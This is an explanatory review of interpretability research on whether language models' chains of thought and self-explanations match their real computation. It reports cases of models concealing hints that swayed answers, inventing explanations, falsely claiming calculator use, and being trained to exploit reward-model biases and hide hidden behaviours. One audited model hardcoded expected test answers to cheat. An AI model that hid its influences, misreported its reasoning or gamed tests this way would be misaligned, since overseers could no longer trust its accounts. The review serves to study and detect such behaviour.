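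The descriptions often contained the model's answer but rarely singled it out from other numbers. Some contained hints of a method, but seldom a coherent line of reasoning. In one of the best examples, Gemma was asked for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). It answered 2, and the description included the slope formula, the value 14/7 and the answer. In another problem, 12 scouts and three leaders each needed three bottles of water. The description included the intermediate value 15 and the answer 45, but not the addition that gives 15. The descriptions for Gemma and Llama were about equally good, and much better than those for Qwen2.5.

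The verbalizer may instead produce these hints by recovering a rough idea of the problem and the answer from the activation, then inventing steps to connect them. For a question about the number of diagonals in an octagon, the description gave the formula n(n − 3)/2 and the answer 20, but neither of the intermediate values, 5 and 40. Anyone who knew the topic and the answer could have supplied the formula. The oracle for Qwen3 clearly did something like this sometimes. It gave fluent solutions to different problems in some cases, and when it could read activations from the problem text, it wrote out solutions even to problems that Qwen3 had got wrong.

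The reconstruction scores don't rule out the rival explanation, that the descriptions were invented from the problem and the answer. A description of real steps should rebuild the activation better than an invented one, but the NLAs' descriptions did no better than invented ones reasonably could. For Qwen2.5, the rebuilt activations were on average further from the real ones than a single constant vector was. Much of that error was a constant offset, and with the offset removed, more than three-quarters of the rebuilt activations were closer than the constant vector. But changing the key number in a problem still made almost no difference to how well the description fitted, so the NLA could distinguish different problems but was barely sensitive to their numbers.

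Exact intermediate values, such as 14/7, are the best evidence that the verbalizer is reading the activations. Its descriptions recovered most problems only loosely, and 14/7 would be hard to calculate from a vague idea of a slope question. But the verbalizer may recover more of the problem than it writes down and do the calculation itself.

Wrong answers make a harder test, because a verbalizer that solved the problem itself would usually describe a sensible method rather than Gemma's mistake. Of 763 descriptions of Gemma's wrong answers, about 3% gave even an ambiguous hint of the mistake, and only two gave a reasonably clear one. In one of those two cases, the problem asked for the smallest positive n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, since 65 = 5 × 13 and 63 = 7 × 9, but Gemma answered 561. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, which are composite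 numbers that pass a common test for primes, and 561 is the smallest of them.

When the researchers edited the description to refer to powers of two and added the resulting difference to Gemma's activation, Gemma answered 6. Two controls weaken this seemingly strong evidence for the description. Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same mistake from the problem and the wrong answer, without seeing the description. Across 65 promising cases, editing the description corrected 11 answers, while applying the edit from another case chosen at random corrected 10, so almost any change to the activation seems to work about as well.

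Some answers may be missing because Gemma had not yet computed them at the layer the verbalizer read. At that layer, a simple probe predicted the first token of Gemma's answer no better than always guessing "1", which was right 35% of the time. At the last layer, the probe was right about 80% of the time.

The researchers suggest a sharper test of the rival explanation, in which a language model would invent descriptions from the problem and the answer until one could be used to rebuild the activation as accurately as the verbalizer's description. If this took very many attempts, and the verbalizer was not using a private code, the verbalizer's description would probably contain information that could not be guessed from the problem and the answer.

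## Do models describe their own reasoning accurately?

A language model can also describe its reasoning without a verbalizer, either in a chain of thought before it answers or in a self-explanation when someone later asks how it got the answer. The two can read alike, but only the chain of thought could have helped produce the answer.

A transformer writes one token at a time, and each token becomes input for later ones. Once a chain of thought contains "B = 5", the model can use that value instead of working it out again. A self-explanation written after the answer can't have helped produce it. While writing the explanation, the model can still attend to activations from the positions where it processed the question, so it might recover something about its method. But it could also make up a plausible method from the question and the answer alone.

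In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed models' answers by inserting reasoning into their chains of thought, then asked the models to explain those answers. When the inserted hints were most extreme, more than 90% of the explanations did not disclose them. The models gave unrelated reasons instead.

### Working backwards from a suggestion

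A chain of thought can affect the answer and still leave out what mattered most. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem in which it had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate such a cosine, at least not directly, but its chain of thought gave the value as 0.8 before multiplying by 5. (In radians, the cosine is about 0.755.)

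In the attribution graph, the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and the coming multiplication by 5, since 4/5 = 0.8. Inhibiting the features for either number made the model less likely to write 0.8, and when the researchers changed the suggested answer, the chain of thought ended at the new one. The model may well have used the written 0.8 to reach its final answer, but it got the 0.8 by working backwards from that answer.

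When the problem used the square root of 0.64 instead, the graph showed that the model found the root of 64, and the model kept the right answer whatever the user suggested. In another version of the cosine problem, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. The graphs don't trace what determines attention, so they could not show why the model relied on the user's suggestion.

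### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). The attribution graph for the answer showed a different procedure.

The graph has two parallel routes. The first is approximate. Features for adding a number near 57 activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The second route finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and then to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the routes give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

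The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. It was also active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation, which the model could calculate by adding the volume number, 36, to 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

The model's explanation therefore matches the graph only in adding 6 and 9. The explanation also includes a carried 1 and an exact sum of the tens, which the graph does not show, and it leaves out the graph's approximate route. The parts of the computation that the graph omits could include a carrying step, but that would not account for the approximate route's absence from the explanation. Both methods give 95, so nobody could detect the mismatch from the model's answers.

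Carrying correctly shows that 36 + 59 = 95, so the explanation justifies the answer even though it misdescribes how the model found it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, most of which presumably describe carrying, and it learned to add as training adjusted its weights until the sums came out right.

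### Hints that change the answer

Few people can check an explanation against an attribution graph, so most tests put a hint in the question and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues biased models' answers with cues such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. The cues changed the answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

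In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave hints about the answers to two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, and checked whether the models mentioned using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. For potentially harmful prompts, the rates fell to 20% and 29%, according to The Decoder's news report *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*.

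Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model chose the hinted answer only when the hint was present. In 10,276 such cases, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time on average, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size had little effect on this rate.

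These figures depend heavily on how the text is judged. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure accepted any chain of thought that contained telltale words, such as "professor", and sent only the rest to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint consisted of | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
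|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer expected by the grading software | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. Models nearly always mentioned the professor, but often didn't make clear that they had relied on the professor's view. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the 39% from 2025. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

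A rough keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers that users would read. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Newer models still follow hints, although Anthropic had suggested that its recent models did so too rarely for the test to be useful. Other researchers repeated the test in 2026 on 30 models, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All 30 models sometimes followed wrong hints, and the GPT-5.6 models rarely mentioned the hints they followed. Many of the newest models show users only a summary of their chain of thought, so some omissions may come from the summary.

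All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap arises because a right hint could only change an answer that the model had got wrong, and models sometimes correct such mistakes without a hint when asked again. After the researchers removed the questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without help, the median gap was 19 points. Young cites a similar result from logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

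### What an unmentioned hint proves

If adding a hint reliably moves answers towards the hinted option, the hint is a cause of the change. A chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint is then an incomplete account of why the model chose that answer, even if the reasoning is sound and the answer is right.

It is harder to draw conclusions about any one answer. Suppose a model switches to option B in 10 of 100 cases when researchers ask again, and in 40 of 100 when they add a hint for B. About 10 of the 40 switches might have happened without the hint. If 20 of the 40 chains of thought mention the hint, the acknowledgement rate is 50%, but it could be as high as 20/30, or 67%, among the roughly 30 switches that the hint caused. Yanda Chen and colleagues corrected for such chance switches, whereas Young's criterion compares a single pair of runs.

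Written steps that omit a hint may still have affected the answer. The hint might lead the model to produce arguments for B, and those arguments might then determine the answer. The omission also doesn't show that the model was hiding anything, because training may never have required it to report what influenced it.

The usual tests also make hints easy to notice. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) studied cues that a model might come across while working as an agent. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle refugees, and the cue reveals the user's politics. The cue was either a plain summary of the user's preferences or raw material such as emails, and it appeared either in the user's message or through a tool.

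A chain of thought counted as complete only if it stated an intention to tailor the answer to the preference. All 15 models stated this intention less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Difficulty reading the cues can't explain the results well, since each of the 11 models checked for this identified the preference in more than 80% of cases. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

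Gema and colleagues also calculated how often an answer follows the preference without any such statement:

unstated adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that state the intention)

If half of the answers follow the preference and 60% of those state the intention, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the preference without stating the intention. Some of these may match the preference by chance, since each question has only two sides. The researchers reduced this problem by excluding cases where the model took a firm position without any cue.

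### Does the answer come before the reasoning?

A chain of thought could also mislead readers by presenting the answer as undecided when the model has already settled on one. Researchers test for this by training small classifiers, called probes, to predict the answer from the model's activations before it appears in the text.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, found that models had not settled on an answer before their chain of thought in short arithmetic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The model writes B = 5, then A = 1 + 5, and finally A = 6. Before Qwen2.5-7B began its chain of thought, the best probe predicted B correctly 50.5% of the time and A only 17.9% of the time. During the chain, these rose to 100% and 97.4%. Eight other models showed the same pattern. When a problem included a variable that the answer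 didn't require, the probes never predicted it well, so the models seem to have calculated only what they needed.

Kudo and colleagues then patched in activations from a different problem. Patching parts of the chain of thought could make the model give the other problem's answer, but patching the original question had little effect. The experiment shows that the answer depends on the chain. Because they kept the written chain fixed, it doesn't test what determined the chain's content, which is where the cosine example went wrong.

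Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, got a different result with general-knowledge questions. They used three methods to try to identify the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at many points in the chain of thought. They applied a probe to the activations, used a prompt to force the model to answer at once, and had a second language model, the monitor, read the text so far and name an answer only if the text supported one.

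On MMLU, a test that mostly requires recall, the probe and the forced answers were often right from the start, while the monitor could identify the answer only later. *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, describes a history question for which the probe assigned high confidence to an answer before the question ended. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the options several times. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

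Boppana and colleagues call the first kind of text performative, without implying deception. They measure how performative it is by how much faster the monitor's accuracy rises than the accuracy of the probe or the forced answers. If the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85% to 95% and the monitor's from 25% to 95%, the rates of increase are 0.1 and 0.7, and the difference is 0.6.

| Model and test | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answers compared with monitor |
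|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The score can be near zero even when the text reveals less than the probe can detect. If the probe starts ahead and both improve at the same rate, the score is zero although the text is always behind.

The arithmetic and general-knowledge results are consistent if a model relies more on its chain of thought for questions it cannot answer without one. A large model can recall many facts in a single forward pass, but it cannot recall the value of A in a newly invented problem. The effect of model size supports this explanation. On the same MMLU questions, a probe could identify the final answer early in the chain of thought of the largest DeepSeek-R1 model, but its accuracy started near chance in the smallest.

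*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) provides further support. The researchers averaged a model's activations just before the chain of thought, separately for questions it went on to answer "yes" and "no", and used the direction between the two averages to predict its answers to new questions. According to Kudo and colleagues, in an earlier version of the study the researchers could predict answers about sports in advance but struggled with a logical deduction task.

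The comparison is imperfect because the probes also differed. Kudo and colleagues' probes each read a single token position. Goodfire found that such probes were right at most 31.85% of the time on MMLU, hardly better than guessing among four options. Probes that combined many positions reached 87.98%. The single-position probes could therefore have missed an early answer in the arithmetic problems, although the patching results make this less likely.

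An early answer may also not be final, because the model may lean towards an answer and use the chain of thought to check it. Boppana and colleagues found about twice as many moments of doubt or realisation in the text, such as "wait", in responses where the probe's confidence was low. But individual moments didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's early decision affects what follows. They used probes to predict whether the model would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations along the direction for this decision reversed it in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The chain of thought then often justified the new decision.

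A chain of thought isn't more complete on harder questions, though the model may need it more. In the 2025 hint experiments, models disclosed hints less often on more complex questions, according to The Decoder. Models can also do useful computation that doesn't appear in the text they write. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that adding meaningless filler tokens, which provide room for more computation, raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46% to 57% on one task and from 72% to 82% on another.

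### Asking for steps the model never wrote

Self-explanations are hard to check because researchers seldom know the real steps. In *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b on four tasks without written reasoning, then asked the models to explain their answers and the rules. The tasks were:

- sorting a list of numbers in increasing order;
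- looking up two symbols in a table, subtracting the smaller number from the larger, and looking up the result in a table of colours;
- playing a game on a four-by-four grid, in which a piece can capture only from certain "hot" squares;
- choosing the first move in a chess puzzle.

The lookup task is the clearest test. If one symbol stands for 7 and the other for 3, the model has to find the colour for their difference, 4. The instructions never mentioned subtraction, and both tables changed with every example, so a model that generalised to new tables almost certainly had to compute the difference.

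Accuracy rose on all four tasks, but the models could explain only the sorting task, and not reliably. For the others, they invented wrong reasons. In the grid game, for example, one model claimed that a move's validity depended on the square between the two pieces. The models may have guessed even the sorting rule, since increasing order is the obvious one. In a version of the lookup task that used addition, the models often stated the rule correctly, but the researchers later found that the models had guessed it about as often before any training.

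The models still couldn't explain their moves when allowed to reason in writing. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train both models on the grid game with a chain of thought, rewarding only good moves. The models learned to play, but their reasoning about the rules was incoherent.

These are small models with very narrow training. A model that could sort lists sometimes failed to insert a number into a sorted list, so it may not have had a general rule to report. Long training on chess also damaged the models' ability to explain anything about chess. Other studies have had more success with simpler facts, such as how much weight models had learned to give different factors when estimating house prices.

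### Training models to report on themselves

Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for describing its computation correctly, so Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to do so in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They used existing interpretability methods to produce the right answers to three kinds of question about Llama 3.1 8B: what text activates a feature, how activation patching affects the output, and how removing part of the input affects it. They then trained several models, including a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, to give these answers.

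The table shows some results for the first kind of question. The middle column is a judge's score for descriptions of features the models had not seen in training, where 100 means full agreement with the reference description. Whole activations had no reference descriptions, so the last column measures how well a description predicts when the model will produce a similar activation.

| Source of the description | New features | Whole activations |
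|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Trained Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Trained Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Trained Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals, because the copy did better than other models that were larger or newer. They found signs of the same advantage on the other two kinds of question. But the older Llama 3 8B described features as well as the copy did. The advantage may therefore come from similar activations, which make the descriptions easier to learn, and need not involve self-knowledge. In another test, the 70-billion-parameter model improved greatly after the researchers trained a conversion between its activations and the smaller model's.

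The training also shares the limits of the methods that supply the answers, such as feature descriptions that leave out a feature's effect on the output. The questions about patching and removed input concern effects, but a model can predict the result of an experiment without describing the steps that lead to it. For example, Claude's account of carrying would have passed a test that checked only the sum.

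### Checking written steps against circuits

Attribution graphs can also help check a chain of thought one step at a time. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) replaced the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders and built a graph for each written step. They summarised each graph with statistics, such as the number of active features and the density of connections, and trained a classifier on these to predict whether the step was correct.

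The researchers measured success with AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 50%. On arithmetic, the classifier scored 92.5% and the best alternative scored 76.5%. On school-level word problems, the scores were 70.2% and 62.6%. The signs of error differed between kinds of task. In some cases, the researchers corrected a mistake by changing a single transcoder feature, which suggests that the graphs had captured part of its cause.

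This method tests whether a step is correct, but a correct step can still misdescribe the computation, as Claude's description of carrying did. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) addresses faithfulness directly. Its program selects a few important tokens in each sentence of a chain of thought, traces a small circuit for them, and compresses each circuit into a list of numbers. It links these lists into a graph of the whole chain and builds a second graph from the model's average activations on each sentence. It treats a large difference between the two graphs as a sign of unfaithfulness.

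The program outperformed earlier detectors on four datasets, but neither graph directly represents what the sentences mean. Even the second graph, which stands for the written reasoning, consists of the model's activations. The labels in the datasets come from visible signs of unfaithfulness, not from knowledge of the model's real steps. High scores therefore show that the program can reproduce those labels, which it could do without detecting a mismatch like the one between how Claude adds numbers and its explanation that it carries digits.

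## Do explanations help predict what a model will do?

Counterfactual prediction tests an explanation even when no one knows the steps the model actually took. An observer sees a question and a model's answer, then predicts how the model will answer a slightly different question. If the observer predicts better after reading the model's explanation, the explanation contained useful information about the model's behaviour.

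*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the test in two phases. The observer first sees the original input, the model's answer to it and a changed input, and predicts the model's new answer. The observer then predicts it again after also seeing the explanation. The first phase is necessary because an observer can often guess the new answer from the question alone.

Suppose an observer predicts 140 of 200 new answers correctly without explanations (70%) and 158 with them (79%). The gain is 9 percentage points. Since the most it could have been is 30 points, the explanations delivered 30% of the possible improvement:

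normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanations had lowered accuracy to 64%, the normalised gain would be −6/30, or −20%.

### Patients, employees and runaway cars

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to the self-explanations of 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answered two-option questions from seven public datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon resign, and whom a car should hit when it can't avoid everyone. For most datasets, the changed questions were other records that differed from the original in at most two features, so that a changed patient, for example, was still realistic. Five language models acted as observers for 7,000 pairs of questions.

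Explanations helped observers predict all 18 models, with normalised gains between 11% and 36.5%. For Qwen 3 32B, they raised the observers' average accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%, a normalised gain of 35.6%. For Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy also reached 81.4%, but it started at 74.0%, so the normalised gain was only 28.4%. A lower normalised gain can therefore mean that a model was easier to predict without explanations. The gain also depends on the observer. The two strongest observers gained about 5 points from the explanations, and the other three gained 11 or 12.

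Part of the improvement came from correcting a bias toward predicting that a model's answer would change. When the answer stayed the same, observers wrongly predicted a change 17–39% of the time without an explanation and 12–20% of the time with one. Almost any sensible explanation might have this effect, because it gives a reason for the original answer that may still apply to the new question.

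Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the Qwen 3 models, it fell from 34.2% to 31.2%. About nine-tenths of the benefit didn't depend on the model explaining itself.

They attribute the remainder to models' privileged access to information about themselves, but the cause may be simpler. A model that has learned to treat chest pain as more important than cholesterol will tend to mention chest pain in its explanation and rely on it for the next patient, even if it can't inspect how it reached its first answer.

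In about 6–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. The rates were highest for the smallest models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

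The normalised gain also varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% on the diabetes questions but 6% on the moral dilemmas, where explanations from Gemma 3 12B made predictions worse (−30.4%). Gains were below 100% partly because the models answered inconsistently. An observer who always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer could have reached a normalised gain of only 77.8%.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran the two-phase test with both people and language models as observers. According to Mayne and colleagues, Hong and Roth's results were also positive.

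### Renaming two parameters

A real conversation may contain hundreds of details that could explain an odd reply, compared with perhaps ten features in a patient record that could explain a diagnosis. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from real conversations.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down, and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of 30 responses misstated the range. When the researchers renamed the parameters to a and b and changed nothing else, only 1 of 30 responses contained the error.

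Further edits narrowed down the cause. With the names "upper" and "lower", Gemma was wrong about 57% of the time. With the names "max" and "min" and a comment explaining what they really did, it was still wrong 73% of the time. Showing Gemma the function alone made no real difference, so the surrounding code wasn't responsible.

An automated program found thousands of such cases. It ran each prompt 30 times, and Claude Opus 4.6 picked out unexpected behaviours and tested possible causes by editing the prompt. The same program can check the reasons a model gives in its chain of thought. When asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B always picked *Phineas and Ferb* and gave its popularity as the reason. The show was first on the list, and when it was listed last, the model picked it in 4 of 30 responses.

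Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out those in between. For example, renaming the parameters lowered the error rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit was labelled true. The false claims came from edits that Opus had considered promising enough to test, so they are hard to dismiss at a glance. Opus also wrote an explanation of each behaviour, but the labels depend only on the measured changes.

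### Three tools that added nothing

The observer in this test was Claude Opus 4.8. It read the conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also use one of three tools that read the target model's activations: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or a sparse autoencoder with labelled features. It could call the tool up to five times per claim.

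The table shows how well the observers separated true from false claims, measured by AUROC, for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Two other observers repeated the test.

| Observer | Conversation only | With oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

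No tool improved on reading the conversation, and two of them made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with Qwen3-8B as the target, with more tool calls, or with all 4,433 claims, including the vague or confounded ones they had filtered out. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising each tool's prompts and settings, without success.

The tools did affect the observers' verdicts. With the NLA, Opus changed its verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to "this edit will have no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out.

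The descriptions nearly always mentioned both the thing that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but they rarely made an explicit causal link between the two. Among 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions contained an explicit link for only three (0.6%). Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the observer's prediction from the conversation improved AUROC by only 0.001.

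In an earlier run, the NLA's descriptions misled the observer. A user had asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions were about giving examples of famous streamers, and xqc is one. The observer concluded that changing the default would make no difference, and lowered its probability that it would from 0.56 to 0.32, but the change eliminated the behaviour. In another case, the NLA helped. Gemma had recommended building a chatbot with a model that cannot generate text, and the descriptions did not reflect the distinction between models that can generate text and models that can't. The observer correctly inferred that reminding Gemma what a chatbot does wouldn't change the recommendation.

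### Training models to predict themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also used the experiments as training data. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. After one of its own responses, each model had to say whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Both models improved substantially on new conversations and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which had read the same conversations without this training.

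The skill carried over to tests with planted hints, which the training had not targeted. In one test, a user describes a personal dispute and gives an opinion about who was in the wrong, and the model has to judge whether its verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model always answered no before training, and afterwards it answered yes in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict.

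Transfer from hints to ordinary questions is harder to achieve than the reverse. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write reasoning that lets an observer predict their answers. Karvonen and colleagues report that the method gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

A model can learn to predict its own behaviour without introspection. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on the same claims about Qwen, Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. Qwen also predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did when both were trained on claims about Llama. These results conflict with Mayne and colleagues' finding that self-explanations have an advantage, and with a finding by Li, Guo and colleagues, who tested the same two models on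 hints. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or that models need more data before it appears across such varied behaviours.

Training models to explain their behaviour in prose worked less well. The resulting explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific predictions about edits were often wrong. Without this training, the models' explanations didn't help any of the five observers, which again contrasts with the results of Mayne and colleagues, plausibly because the tasks differ. A model that explains a diagnosis by listing symptoms will often name the one that mattered. This is less likely when a model explains its misreading of a long script, because it has many more details to choose from.

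### Finding behaviours that researchers planted

Tools that read activations have done better in audits, where researchers train a model to hide something and an investigator tries to discover it. One example is the activation oracle that recovered models' secret words. Karvonen and colleagues also gave that oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after extra training. Although the activations came from a harmless, unrelated prompt, the oracle identified the training data as risky financial advice.

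Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs in a more elaborate audit of a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its training data had included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training had taught Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. To succeed, an investigator, another Claude model, had to show that Haiku had learned about the biases as a documented phenomenon.

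Investigators with an NLA could do this without access to the training data. Typically, they got Haiku to add chocolate to a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of its activations, and found references to known reward model biases. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea connecting them. However, the NLA didn't significantly increase the number of habits investigators found, and descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the earlier rules undervalued it.

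The tools looked less useful in a broader comparison. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from documents describing it and others from sample conversations. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess to it. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

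Five tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest versions, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on versions that had learned from conversations. When the training explicitly penalised confessions, the tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points. The best tool overall, which needed no access to activations, had the model continue many varied pieces of raw text outside the usual chat format. It raised success across all versions from 35.5% to 58.0%.

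### Why planted behaviours are easier to find

Karvonen and colleagues think that planted behaviours leave unusual content in the activations. If a model's activations represent "moon" when the prompt doesn't mention it, a tool can reveal the behaviour just by naming the word. In the randomNum example, max and min are already in the prompt, so an observer needs to know whether they cause the error. This account fits well with the fact that the NLA's descriptions rarely state causes. It also fits the pattern that Sheshadri and colleagues found, since a model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour is more likely to represent that behaviour as a topic.

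An auditor also has to think of the right hypothesis, whereas the observer in the prediction test is given one and has to judge it. Tools may be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for judging them. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this advantage would matter much for explaining a known behaviour. They described four behaviours that NLAs had helped to explain, including Claude's unexpected replies in Russian, to older Claude models that couldn't have read the NLA study. For each behaviour, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. However, the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which might have made guessing easier.

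In audits, suggestions can be valuable because the investigator doesn't yet know what behaviour to look for. But the investigator may still miss the behaviour after getting a good clue. One of the AuditBench models cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked only general coding questions and missed the cheating.

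The activations may also not contain the causal link at all, in which case finding it would require studying the weights or circuits. Denamganaï's experiments with hints suggest this isn't the whole explanation, because the activations there did contain the information and the NLA's descriptions left it out. A ceiling on performance is a less likely explanation. In a version of the test with a reasoning model, Karvonen and colleagues kept only the claims the observer was unsure about, and the tools still didn't help.

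### What the test leaves out

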